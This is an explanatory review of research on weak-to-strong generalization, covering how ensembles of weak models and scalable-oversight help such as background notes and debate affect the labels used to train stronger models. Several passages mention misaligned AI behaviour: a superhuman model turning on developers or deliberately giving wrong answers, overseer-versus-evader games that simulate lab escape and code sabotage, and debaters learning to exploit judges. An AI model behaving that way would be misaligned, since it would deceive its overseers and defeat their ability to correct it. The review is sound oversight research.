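# Combining Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning to Improve Weak-to-Strong Generalization

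## The weak-to-strong experiment and what the paper proposed

Jitao Sang, Yuhang Wang and six colleagues at Beijing Jiaotong University posted *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* in February 2024. They tested whether improving the judgements of a less capable AI model would improve a more capable model trained on them. Most of their methods made the less capable model more accurate, by about nine percentage points in the best case. The more capable model gained at most 2.5 points, and in some cases it gained nothing or became slightly less accurate.

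Developers steer chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model wrote a million lines of intricate code, even expert reviewers might be unable to tell whether it was safe to run, and their ratings would then be a poor guide for training. Researchers at OpenAI called the task of aligning superhuman models "superalignment". In 2023 they had no broadly superhuman model to experiment on, so they used the weak-to-strong setup as a substitute.

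### Small models supervising large ones

The substitute came from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They let a small model play the part of the human supervisor and a large model the part of the superhuman system. For any task with known answers, the experiment has three steps:

1. Finetune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher. It then labels a fresh set of examples, with some mistakes.
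2. Finetune a large pretrained model on the weak teacher's labels. This is the strong student.
3. Finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

The student's score usually falls somewhere between the other two, and Burns and colleagues summarised its position with a fraction they called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

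$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{teacher accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{teacher accuracy}}$$

Suppose a teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 72%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.6. Now suppose somebody improves the teacher to 70% and the student rises to 75%. The student is better than before, yet it has recovered only 5 of 10 points, and PGR has dropped to 0.5. So the two measures can move in opposite directions when the teacher changes, and changing the teacher is what Sang and colleagues set out to do. (They reported accuracies only, having trained no strong ceiling.)

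Training pushes a student to reproduce its teacher's labels, including the mistakes, so it isn't obvious that the student should ever beat the teacher. Burns and colleagues suggested that it can because pretraining has already given the large model most of the ability the task requires. The labels only have to draw that ability out, and flawed labels may be enough.

They tried this on models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 finetuned on the labels of a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. They then added a confidence loss, a training term that reinforces the student's own predictions even where they disagree with the weak labels. This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher paired with the largest student, although it did slightly worse than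 plain finetuning for smaller students. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), said the resulting model performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Results were much worse on reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Plain finetuning recovered roughly 10% of the gap on this task, which is the closest of those tested to how developers align chatbots.

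These figures are now out of date. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. Nine AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97 within five days. One of the agents' methods had scored 0.78 on small models, but when the team tried it in Anthropic's production training system, the gain was within the noise.

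Burns and colleagues also named two ways their experiment might be easier than the real problem. They called one of them imitation saliency. A future model trained on a vast amount of human writing will be very good at predicting what a person would say, so it could learn to reproduce its human supervisor's errors. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting small language models, and in the experiments larger students copied their teachers' errors less than smaller students did.

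Burns and colleagues' other worry was pretraining leakage. The large models had read text in which people perform the tested tasks, which may have made the ability artificially easy to draw out. Pretraining data would contain no such demonstrations of a superhuman skill. As an example, they thought it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data included questions similar to those in SciQ, a dataset of school science questions. Sang and colleagues ran all their experiments on SciQ, so the worry applies fully to their work. Burns and colleagues partly addressed it with a computer vision experiment in which AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised newer models that had seen no classification labels in pretraining. The newer models still performed much better than AlexNet.

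Later work confirms that weak-to-strong generalization depends heavily on pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive stages of pretraining) from two open model families. Only the later checkpoints surpassed their teachers, and the transition was fairly abrupt. This fits the idea that weak labels draw out ability the student already has. It doesn't settle the question of leakage, because later checkpoints have both more ability and more exposure to human answers.

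### Strengthening the supervisor instead

Weak-to-strong training uses the supervisor's judgements as they are and tries to train a model that outperforms the supervisor. Scalable oversight tries to improve the judgements by using AI to help the supervisor judge work they could not judge well alone. For instance, one model might point out flaws in another's answer, or two models might argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. These methods usually depend on some helpful feature of the task, most importantly that checking an answer is easier than producing it.

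In December 2023 two researchers argued that scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization should be combined. Jan Leike, who coauthored the OpenAI paper, wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023) that either approach would solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but that he expected to need both. He listed several ways to combine them. In one, people judge a set of debates between models, and developers then train their strongest model to extend those judgements to debates that no person has seen. In another, developers use scalable oversight wherever they can and fall back on generalization for tasks where checking the work is no easier than doing it.

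Leike also disliked that applying weak-to-strong generalization to tasks nobody can check requires a "leap of faith on generalization". A superhuman model would probably recognize when its developers were taking that leap, which would make it a natural moment for the model to turn on them. He preferred to use the technique to cross-check other methods or to get more use out of scarce human judgements.

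Ansh Radhakrishnan, writing on the forum LessWrong the same month, described the two approaches as orthogonal ways to train a model on tasks where its overseers have trouble evaluating the labels. He concluded that researchers should treat them as a single research direction, mix them freely, and test any method of one kind against baselines of the other. Few had done so because an assisted supervisor has to follow instructions, and in 2023 only fairly capable models could do that. But generalization experiments are most interesting when the supervisor is far weaker than the student, and a GPT-2-level teacher is far too weak to make use of assistance.

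Sang and colleagues faced this constraint two months later. They used GPT-2 models for the experiments in which several weak teachers voted. When the teacher had to use help, they switched to a newer Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters. Its student had 7 billion parameters, so the gap in size was modest.

### The case for a better teacher

Sang and colleagues read the OpenAI results as showing that better weak teachers produced better students, while a larger student under the same teacher improved only trivially. They inferred that a wider capability gap makes generalization harder, so they proposed narrowing the gap by strengthening the teacher through ensemble learning and scalable oversight. Ensemble learning combines the predictions of several weak models, trained either in parallel (bagging) or in sequence (boosting). In scalable oversight, a stronger auxiliary model helps the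 weak teacher label data by supplying background knowledge or debating the answer.

The OpenAI data support only part of this reading. PGR did rise with teacher size on both language tasks and chess puzzles. But the claim about the gap holds only for chess, where PGR fell as students grew. On language tasks, PGR rose with student size and was often above 50% for the largest students. That figure is a median over 22 datasets, so SciQ, which is one of those language tasks, might be an exception. Still, on this evidence, it is doubtful that the gap itself does any harm on such a task, and the better reason for strengthening the teacher is that more accurate labels help.

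SciQ consists of multiple-choice questions, which Sang and colleagues, following OpenAI, turned into a yes/no task. They paired each question once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, and the model had to classify each answer as right or wrong. For example, a question about what organic chemistry studies is labeled 0 when paired with "hydrogen" and 1 when paired with the correct answer. Since the two labels are equally common, guessing scores 50%.

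The researchers split 10,000 questions from the SciQ training set evenly into two training sets, each with 5,000 questions and 10,000 pairs. They used another 1,000 questions (2,000 pairs) for validation and 1,000 more (2,000 pairs) for testing. In the ensemble experiments, the weak teachers trained on the correct labels of one training set and then labelled the other, and the student learned from those labels. The teachers labelled a separate set because they would look more accurate than they were on questions they had trained on.

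### From human supervisors to a chain of models

The experiments were meant as the start of a larger two-phase plan. The phases follow a distinction OpenAI had drawn between broadly superhuman models and superintelligence. Leike estimated that broadly superhuman models would be up to about four orders of magnitude of effective pretraining compute beyond human level, and superintelligence more than ten. He stressed that these figures were guesses.

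In phase 1, the models are only slightly more capable than humans. People still supervise them with help from AI assistants, and their separate judgements are combined into one. All the methods Sang and colleagues tested belong to this phase, with weak models used in place of the human supervisors.

Phase 2 begins when people can no longer follow what the models do, even with assistance. Sang and colleagues proposed that the strongest model aligned so far should then supervise the next, stronger model as an automated evaluator. Each newly aligned model becomes the evaluator for the one after it. They called this recursive weak-to-strong generalization. The advantage is that the supervisor improves along with the student, so the gap between them never exceeds one generation. They added that the tasks must also get harder each round, so that every model is aligned on the most demanding work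 it can do. Leike's plan for superintelligence was instead to align a superhuman automated researcher with existing techniques and have it look for a solution.

Sang and colleagues never tested phase 2. The nearest experiment was one that Burns and colleagues had run, called bootstrapping. They trained a model on the labels of a smaller one, used it to label data for a larger one, and continued through two intermediate sizes to the largest. This clearly beat training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels on chess puzzles. The improvement was small on language tasks, and there was none on reward modelling. This pattern makes sense, because a wide gap between the models had reduced PGR only on chess, so the other tasks had no such loss for smaller steps to prevent. The results make recursion seem less promising for tasks like SciQ.

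A more general objection is that errors may accumulate along the chain. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their teachers at a higher rate than the teachers were right, so they had copied some mistakes. In a long chain, each student would pass on these inherited mistakes and add its own. The reply is that a student that beats its teacher is also a better labeller, so accuracy can rise as long as each student improves on the last. But a systematic bias could survive at every step while average accuracy improved, and in phase 2 there would be no answer key to expose it. Sang and colleagues conceded part of this in their conclusion, which calls for feasibility experiments on the recursive setup and for ways to verify and calibrate alignment so that the evaluator doesn't undergo "value drift".

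Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain of overseers would hold. They modelled each link as a game between an overseer and a stronger system trying to evade it, and rated both sides on the Elo scale familiar from chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is $E_G$ and the evader's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

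which comes to 1 in 11 when the overseer is 400 points behind. Every link has to hold, so the probabilities multiply: five links that each hold 90% of the time give a chain that holds 59% of the time. Dividing a large gap into more links makes each one safer and at the same time adds another place to fail.

Engels and colleagues measured language models in four such games and calculated the best number of links for each. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance that oversight would succeed was 9.4% in a simulated escape from a laboratory, 10.0% in detecting sabotaged code, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in judging debates, where a coin flip would score 50%. The chances generally fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Adding links improved the chances when greater ability helped overseers more than evaders. When a game favoured the evader at equal ability,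 a single link was best, so the one-generation gap that Sang and colleagues recommend is not always the right choice. The calculation multiplies results from single links, but Engels and colleagues noted that in practice the links may depend on one another, which could make errors compound or shrink.

Two experiments from 2026 trained actual chains. Both used tasks with known answers, so they provide evidence about accumulating error but little about values. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) built a chain on chess puzzles, from a model with 0.6 billion parameters up to one with 14 billion. Plain chaining barely helped. The final student solved 39.1% of the puzzles, against 38.1% for a student trained directly on the smallest model's labels. When they filtered the labels with a small network that uses the teacher's internal activations to predict whether each label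 is correct, the chain reached 48.2%, against 44.1% for filtered labels without a chain and 40.0% for training on an equal number of correct labels. This is the best evidence so far that a chain can compound gains. But the filter was trained on puzzles with known solutions, and a phase 2 evaluator would work on problems where such solutions are scarce or missing.

The other experiment, reported in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave evidence against chaining. It used mathematics problems and models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The student writes its own solutions, and the teacher grades each word-sized piece by the probability it assigns to that piece. Every chain gave the student a lower peak than training it directly from the smallest teacher, even though the intermediate teachers were more accurate than the smallest one. More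 generally, Bao and colleagues found that when two teachers had equal scores, students learned more from the smaller one. Accuracy therefore doesn't fully measure how useful a teacher is, which complicates the case for making teachers more accurate. Accuracy still matters a good deal, though. With teachers trained directly on the task, moving from the smallest to the largest raised the 14-billion-parameter student's peak from 77.7% to 87.3%.

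## Training the student on the votes of several weak models

The two kinds of voting that Sang and colleagues tried, bagging and boosting, both depend on the weak models making different mistakes.

### When a majority beats its members

Suppose 17 models each answer 66% of yes/no questions correctly, and their errors are independent, so that one model's mistake on a question makes a mistake by another no more likely. The majority is right whenever at least nine models are right, which has probability

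$$\sum_{k=9}^{17}\binom{17}{k}\,0.66^{k}\,0.34^{17-k}\approx 0.92$$

If all 17 models fail on the same questions, the majority fails on them too and accuracy stays at 66%.

Sang and colleagues combined the votes of 17 copies of GPT-2-small, each trained on a different sample of the data. The vote scored 68.9%, compared with 66.1% for a single GPT-2-small. Three models with 66.1% accuracy and independent errors would have reached 73%. Each of the 17 was probably a little less accurate than the single model, because it was trained on fewer distinct examples. But 17 independent models would reach 80% even if each were right only 60% of the time, so the errors of the GPT-2 models must have largely coincided.

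The same thing happens with newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge the same 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. A standard formula converts a correlation $\rho$ among $k$ voters into an equivalent number of independent voters:

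$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For this panel, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, since $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is about 2.6 here.

### Bagging

Bagging tries to make the mistakes differ by giving each model different material to learn from. Sang and colleagues varied the material in three ways:

- They trained each model on a different sample of the 10,000 training pairs. Some samples were random subsets of 4,000 to 8,000 pairs. Others were bootstrap samples, which consist of 10,000 draws with replacement, so that some pairs appear several times and roughly a third never appear.
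- They gave each model's final classifier a different random 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the features that GPT-2-medium computes in its output layer.
- They trained classifiers on different hidden layers of GPT-2-medium, from the 10th to the 24th, since each layer represents the text differently.

"Combining Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning to Improve Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tests two ways of counting the weak models' votes. In hard voting, each model casts one vote and the majority wins. Soft voting averages the models' probabilities. If three models put the probability that an answer is correct at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, hard voting rejects the answer by two to one, while soft voting accepts it with an average of 0.57.

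With different data samples, a group generally needed more than five models to beat a single model trained on all the data, and the improvement levelled off after about ten. Bootstrap samples worked best. Results with random subsets improved until the subsets reached about 7,000 pairs, probably because larger subsets overlap more and produce more similar models. Using only 10% of the output features reduced accuracy considerably. The layer method worked best with 13 classifiers, on layers 10 to 22.

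The researchers then trained students on the labels of the best groups:

| Teacher | Teacher accuracy | GPT-2-medium student | GPT-2-large student | GPT-2-XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2-small | 0.661 | 0.659 | 0.676 | 0.682 |
| 17 GPT-2-small, bootstrap | 0.689 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.682 |
| One GPT-2-medium | 0.694 | – | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| 7 GPT-2-medium, bootstrap | 0.714 | – | 0.727 | 0.738 |
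| 13 layers of GPT-2-medium | 0.719 | – | 0.721 | 0.731 |

Pooling GPT-2-small models improved the teacher by 2.8 points and the three students by 1.9, 1.2 and 0 points. Two of the students had beaten the single-model teacher, but none beat the pooled one, so no weak-to-strong generalization remained. The results were better with GPT-2-medium, where pooling improved the teacher by 2.0 points and the students by 1.0 and 0.8, and the students still beat their teacher.

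Sang and colleagues thought that larger students gained less because the gap between teacher and student was too wide. That fits the GPT-2-small rows, but with GPT-2-medium the two students gained almost the same amount. Another possible explanation is that voting and student training correct some of the same mistakes. Voting cancels errors that vary randomly from model to model and leaves the shared ones. A student is also least likely to copy random errors, because they have no pattern it could learn. If so, many of the labels that the vote corrected would have done the student little harm anyway. This is a conjecture, because nobody checked which labels the vote changed.

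The layer method produced the most accurate teacher in the table, but its students did worse than those from bootstrapping. Sang and colleagues suggested that bootstrap samples preserve a more robust diversity among the models. The layer classifiers all learned from the same examples, so any quirk in those examples could have affected all of them. But the students' scores differ by only 0.6 and 0.7 points, which could easily be chance on 2,000 test pairs.

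### Boosting

Boosting trains the models one after another and directs each at the examples that earlier ones got wrong. In AdaBoost, the classic version, every example has a weight, and all weights start out equal. After training a model, the algorithm adds up the weights of the examples it misclassified, as a share of the total. This is the weighted error $e$. The model's say in the final vote is

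$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

which is large for an accurate model and zero for one that does no better than guessing. The algorithm then multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by $e^{\alpha}$ (here the base of natural logarithms, not the error) and the weight of each correctly classified one by $e^{-\alpha}$, and rescales the total. After this step the misclassified examples hold exactly half of all the weight. The model just trained would therefore score 50% on the reweighted data, and the next one has to find something that its predecessor missed.

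Gradient boosting keeps a running total of its models' predictions. At each step, it trains a new model to predict the difference between that total and the correct labels, then adds a scaled-down version of the new model's output to the total.

Sang and colleagues ran three rounds of each method with GPT-2-small:

| Teacher | Teacher accuracy | GPT-2-medium student | GPT-2-large student | GPT-2-XL student |
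|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2-small | 0.685 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.685 |
| AdaBoost | 0.686 | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.676 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.695 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 0.679 |

The single GPT-2-small model starts from 0.685 here and from 0.661 in the bagging experiment, so figures are comparable only within a table. AdaBoost did not change the teacher's score and made every student slightly worse. Gradient boosting raised the teacher's score by a point, which helped one student, hurt another and left the third unchanged.

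The scores of the individual models explain why AdaBoost helped so little. The first model scored 0.685, the second 0.638 and the third 0.52, which is close to guessing. As an illustration, using one minus each score as the error in the formula gives the three votes weights of about 0.39, 0.28 and 0.04. The first model outweighs the other two together, so the ensemble always gives the same answers as the first model. The real weights would differ, because AdaBoost computes them from weighted training error, not test accuracy. Still, the ensemble scored 0.686, close to the 0.685 expected from these illustrative weights.

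Gradient boosting deteriorated more slowly. Its first five models scored 0.692, 0.689, 0.668, 0.620 and 0.542, and the ensemble got worse after two or three models. Even at 0.695, the ensemble was only 0.3 points better than its first model.

The later AdaBoost models barely reduced their loss during training. Sang and colleagues concluded that the reweighted data, dominated by difficult examples, no longer resembled the dataset as a whole. This is plausible for a test of scientific knowledge. If GPT-2-small hasn't learned what a catalyst is, training it more heavily on a question about catalysts won't help it much with other questions. Boosting was designed for cases where the hard examples have something in common that a new model can learn.

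### Boosting token by token

Later researchers had more success with boosting. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, remarked that Sang and colleagues had seen "limited gains" on yes/no tasks, and adapted AdaBoost to models that write out their answers. They treated every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer as a separate example with its own weight. Each round has four steps:

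1. Draw a sample of tokens according to their weights and train a new copy of the weak model on those tokens only.
2. Compute the new model's weighted error $e$. Stop if it is no lower than $e_{\text{pre}}$, the error of the pretrained model before any finetuning.
3. Give the new model the voting weight $\alpha = \ln\frac{1-e}{e} + \ln\frac{e_{\text{pre}}}{1-e_{\text{pre}}}$.
4. Raise the weights of the tokens it got wrong.

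The models label a new question by writing a single answer together. At each position, the algorithm averages their next-token probabilities using the voting weights and samples a token from the result. On multiple-choice tests, it then selects the option closest to the answer.

The extra term in the voting weight replaces AdaBoost's requirement that a model be right more than half the time, a threshold that makes little sense when there are thousands of possible tokens. The usual correction for many classes adds the logarithm of the number of classes, but with a whole vocabulary that term is so large that all the models get nearly equal weight. Under the new rule, a model gets a positive weight if it improves on the pretrained model.

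With up to five Qwen2.5 models of 3 billion parameters as teachers and a 7-billion-parameter student, accuracy rose on all three question sets (ARC covers science, Quartz covers qualitative relationships and Math-MC covers mathematics):

| Dataset | Teacher, single → boosted | Student, single → boosted teacher | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 54.0% → 57.0% | 56.7% → 58.7% | 59.4% |
| Quartz | 81.3% → 85.2% | 85.0% → 88.1% | 88.8% |
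| Math-MC | 61.7% → 64.0% | 62.9% → 65.0% | 65.9% |

The students kept between two thirds and nine tenths of the teacher's improvement, while among the students of the pooled GPT-2-small models, only the smallest kept as much as two thirds. However, the setups differed in an important way, because the students here also trained on the correctly labelled half of the data, which the teachers had learned from. On Math-MC, that half alone brought the student to 62.9%, so a single teacher's labels added nothing, and the boosted labels added 2.1 points. When the teachers trained on easy questions and labelled hard ones, the students' gains on ARC and Quartz were smaller, at 1.3 and 2.4 points.

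Weighting the votes was essential. When Agrawal and colleagues gave all five models an equal vote, the 3-billion-parameter group did worse than a single model on each of these datasets, including by 5 points on Quartz.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran ordinary AdaBoost on SciQ, using the code and setup from the original OpenAI experiment. This is the closest to a repeat of the boosting test by Sang and colleagues, and it used some of the same GPT-2 models. This time teachers improved significantly, so the failure in 2024 was not an inevitable consequence of using AdaBoost on SciQ. Accuracy rose by 6.5% on average when the data were split at random and by 3% when teachers trained on easy questions and students on hard ones. In one pairing, GPT-2-medium teaching GPT-2-large, PGR exceeded 1, meaning that the student beat the strong ceiling, though a small fluctuation can cause this if the teacher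 and the ceiling are close. The smallest teachers still failed to help the largest students on the easy-to-hard split. Neither group investigated why the results differ. One possible reason is that Agrawal and colleagues used a validation set to choose the number of rounds, whereas Sang and colleagues fixed it at three.

### Learning whom to trust

Boosting needs correct labels to compute its voting weights. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to set these weights without correct labels. They studied teachers labelling unfamiliar data, such as tissue images from a hospital not in the teachers' training set. Teachers that differ only in their random starting point perform about equally well on familiar data, but their accuracy varies more on unfamiliar data, so knowing which ones to trust matters more.

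Their method, RAVEN, learns the weights while it trains the student. It starts with the examples on which all the teachers agree, weighting the teachers equally. Then, on the full dataset, it alternates between adjusting the student to fit the pooled labels and adjusting the weights so that the pooled labels fit the student. A teacher's weight increases when its labels match what the student has learned so far. Without starting with the agreed examples, the weights could shift towards whichever teacher happened to resemble the untrained student.

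On three image datasets with unfamiliar data, students of a single teacher averaged 46.8% accuracy, students of three equally weighted teachers 49.7%, and RAVEN's students 51.5%. The strong ceiling was 81.2%, so most of the gap remained. RAVEN usually gave the most accurate teacher the highest weight. It also did best when the teachers had different architectures or came from different data sources.

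The equal-weight results match the small gains that Sang and colleagues saw with bagging, though the models are much newer. On familiar data, pooling three teachers changed the student's accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, and by 0.1 points in either direction on Amazon reviews. A plain vote among nearly identical teachers does little for the student. The larger gains came when some teachers were clearly better than others and the method could identify them.

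### When a better teacher is no better for the student

So far the differences in question have been those among teachers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at differences between the teacher and the student. They measured how often two models agree, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

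Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, computed from the probabilities the models assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracies. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent.

Goel and colleagues found that, across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students gained more from weak-to-strong training when they were less similar to their teachers beforehand (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85). Much of this reflects the accuracy gap between the two models. When they controlled for that gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still statistically significant. They could not establish causation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without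 also changing its abilities.

In a further test, the researchers took the questions that the teacher got right and that the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. Weak-to-strong students answered 42% of these correctly, so they had apparently learned something from the teacher that the strong model did not already have. The usual explanation, that weak labels merely draw out existing ability, does not account for this. The result also means that the strong ceiling is not a true upper limit. It favours teachers that know different things from the student. Using GPT-2 models to teach larger GPT-2 models is unpromising in that respect, and the problem may be growing, because Goel and colleagues found that among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

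Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved that a teacher's accuracy does not determine its value to the student. Their result covers linear students, such as a single linear layer trained on top of a frozen pretrained model, with error measured as the average squared distance from the truth. A linear student can represent only some patterns. In the simplest case, training on a teacher's labels copies the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent, $e_{\text{in}}$, and discards the part that it can't, $e_{\text{out}}$:

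$$\text{teacher's error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

$A$ is the error the student would have even with correct labels, because some of the truth is also beyond what it can represent.

Their example has two dimensions, and the student can represent only one of them. Let $A$ be 2, and compare two teachers that each have an error of 5. If 1 unit of the teacher's error lies in the student's dimension and 4 lie outside it, the student does not pick up the 4, and its error is 2 + 1 = 3, lower than its teacher's. If 4 units lie in the student's dimension and 1 lies outside it, the student copies the 4, and its error is 2 + 4 = 6, higher than its teacher's.

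The same reasoning applies to votes. Weighting the teachers to make the pooled labels as accurate as possible can nearly exclude a teacher whose large errors all lie outside the student's dimension, even though the student would do best by relying on that teacher. The reasoning also gives some support to the conjecture about bagging, because a vote that removes only errors the student would have discarded improves the combined teacher but leaves the student unchanged. This support is limited because GPT-2 students are not linear and all of Li and Cai's experiments used synthetic data.

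They also showed that no method can always find the best weights from unlabelled data. They constructed two situations in which the inputs and the teachers' labels are identical but the correct labels differ. The student does best when the first teacher gets 5/8 of the weight in one situation and 3/8 in the other. RAVEN can still work well in practice, as it does on benchmarks, but it can't be guaranteed to find the best weights. A modest number of correct labels would be enough to tell the situations apart. In Li and Cai's analysis, the number required depends on how many teachers there are and how noisy the labels are, but doesn't grow with the size of the student's representation.

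## Letting a stronger model help the weak teacher

Voting can only combine the weak models' own answers, so Sang and colleagues also tried giving the weak teacher information and arguments from a stronger model.

GPT-2 models cannot follow instructions well enough to use such help, so the teacher in these experiments was Qwen-1.8B-chat, a small model trained to follow instructions. Qwen-7B-base was both the student and the auxiliary model. It is a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

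The GPT-2 teachers had trained on correct SciQ labels, but this teacher had no training on the task. It answered each question in words, and a rule converted "Yes" to 1 and "No" to 0. The researchers trained the student on 5,000 of these labels, half of them 1 and half 0. Without any help, the teacher scored 0.676 and its student 0.826, a 15-point gap that was far wider than in any of the GPT-2 experiments.

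### Background notes

SciQ mostly tests factual knowledge, and a small model lacks many of the facts. Sang and colleagues had the auxiliary model supply them. They called this method "interaction", although the help goes only one way:

1. The teacher writes a background note of at most 30 words on each of a random sample of questions.
2. The auxiliary model reads a few of these questions and notes, followed by a new question, and writes a note on the new question in the same format.
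3. The teacher reads this note together with the question and the proposed answer, and replies "Yes" or "No".

The weaker model provides sample notes for the stronger one because a base model often fails to follow a plain request for a note but readily continues a pattern. Sang and colleagues thought the quality of the sample notes mattered little, since they only have to show the format. The auxiliary model receives the question but not the proposed answer, so its note doesn't argue for or against that answer.

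The notes raised the teacher's accuracy from 0.676 to 0.749 and the student's from 0.826 to 0.848. The researchers used ChatGPT to sort the test questions into five school subjects and found that the teacher improved in four of them, with a particularly large gain in chemistry. The student's gain of 2.2 points is larger than any student's gain from voting, but only about 30% of the teacher's gain.

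### The helper is a copy of the student

The auxiliary model and the student both start as Qwen-7B, which makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose a question asks which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, and the auxiliary model's note contains the words "carbon dioxide". The teacher can then label a proposed answer just by checking whether it matches the note. Its label gives the student information that came from another copy of the same model and that the student presumably already had.

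One way to examine this would be to have the auxiliary model label the data alone, but Sang and colleagues don't report how accurate it would be. The nearest figure comes from an experiment in which they prompted Qwen-7B-base with five examples labelled by the unaided teacher. Without finetuning, it scored 0.819, which is 7 points higher than the teacher scored with the notes. With five labels from the assisted teacher, it scored 0.821. If the only goal were accurate labels for SciQ, it would be better to use the auxiliary model without the teacher. These figures also suggest that the training labels added little to the student's accuracy, since training on 5,000 labels from the unaided teacher brought it only to 0.826.

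The natural reply is that the method is supposed to draw on knowledge the student already has, since Burns and colleagues presented weak supervision as a way to elicit a strong model's existing abilities. Developers might still want a weak teacher in between because they trust it. A superhuman model could know the right answer and give a different one, which would make its own labels worthless.

This reply is right about the purpose, but it makes the teacher's value depend on catching bad help, which the experiment didn't test. Qwen-7B-base's notes were at worst mistaken, not deliberately misleading. The teacher most needs a note when it lacks the relevant knowledge, but then it is also least able to detect a false one. Since the student is the same model as the helper, it may well make the same error, and a label based on the false note would reinforce it. Goel and colleagues found that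 students gained more from teachers unlike themselves, but these notes probably make the teacher's judgements more like the student's.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested what happens when a helper is often misleading. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments such as supersonic passenger flight. A single adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, argued for the statement it was assigned, and the judge could ask it questions. The accuracy of 80 human judges barely changed, going from 51% to 49%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same kind of exchange, its accuracy fell from 84% to 77%.

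### Debate

Debate adds an opponent who can expose a misleading helper. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed it in 2018, arguing that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with AI feedback, concluded that models trained through debate will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless developers restrict them. Word limits prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

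The debaters in the 2024 experiment had no such training. They were two copies of Qwen-7B-base, again imitating examples in the prompt:

1. One copy explains why the proposed answer is correct, and the other explains why it is incorrect.
2. Each copy reads the other's explanation and updates its own. They do this twice, which makes three rounds in all.
3. The teacher reads the two latest explanations and replies with only "Yes" or "No".

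The exchange was milder than the word "debate" suggests. The prompt told each copy to use the other's explanation as additional information and did not ask for a rebuttal. The researchers had the teacher label the data after every round and trained a student on each set of labels:

| Help given to the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.676 | 0.826 |
| Background notes | 0.749 | 0.848 |
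| Debate, round 1 | 0.642 | 0.819 |
| Debate, round 2 | 0.662 | 0.822 |
| Debate, round 3 | 0.667 | 0.822 |

Hearing both sides lowered the teacher's score. Later rounds recovered most of the loss, but the score stayed below the teacher's unaided level. Sang and colleagues attributed the partial recovery to more concise and focused arguments. The students' scores fell by 0.4 to 0.7 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

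Sang and colleagues give an example of what went wrong. The question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was "hydrogen". One debater defended this answer, conceding that hydrogen is not always counted as organic but pointing out that it is the most abundant element in living organisms. The other explained that organic chemistry studies compounds containing carbon. The teacher accepted "hydrogen" as correct. Without the debate, it had rejected "hydrogen" and given "organic compounds" as the correct answer, although its explanation contained a chemical error.

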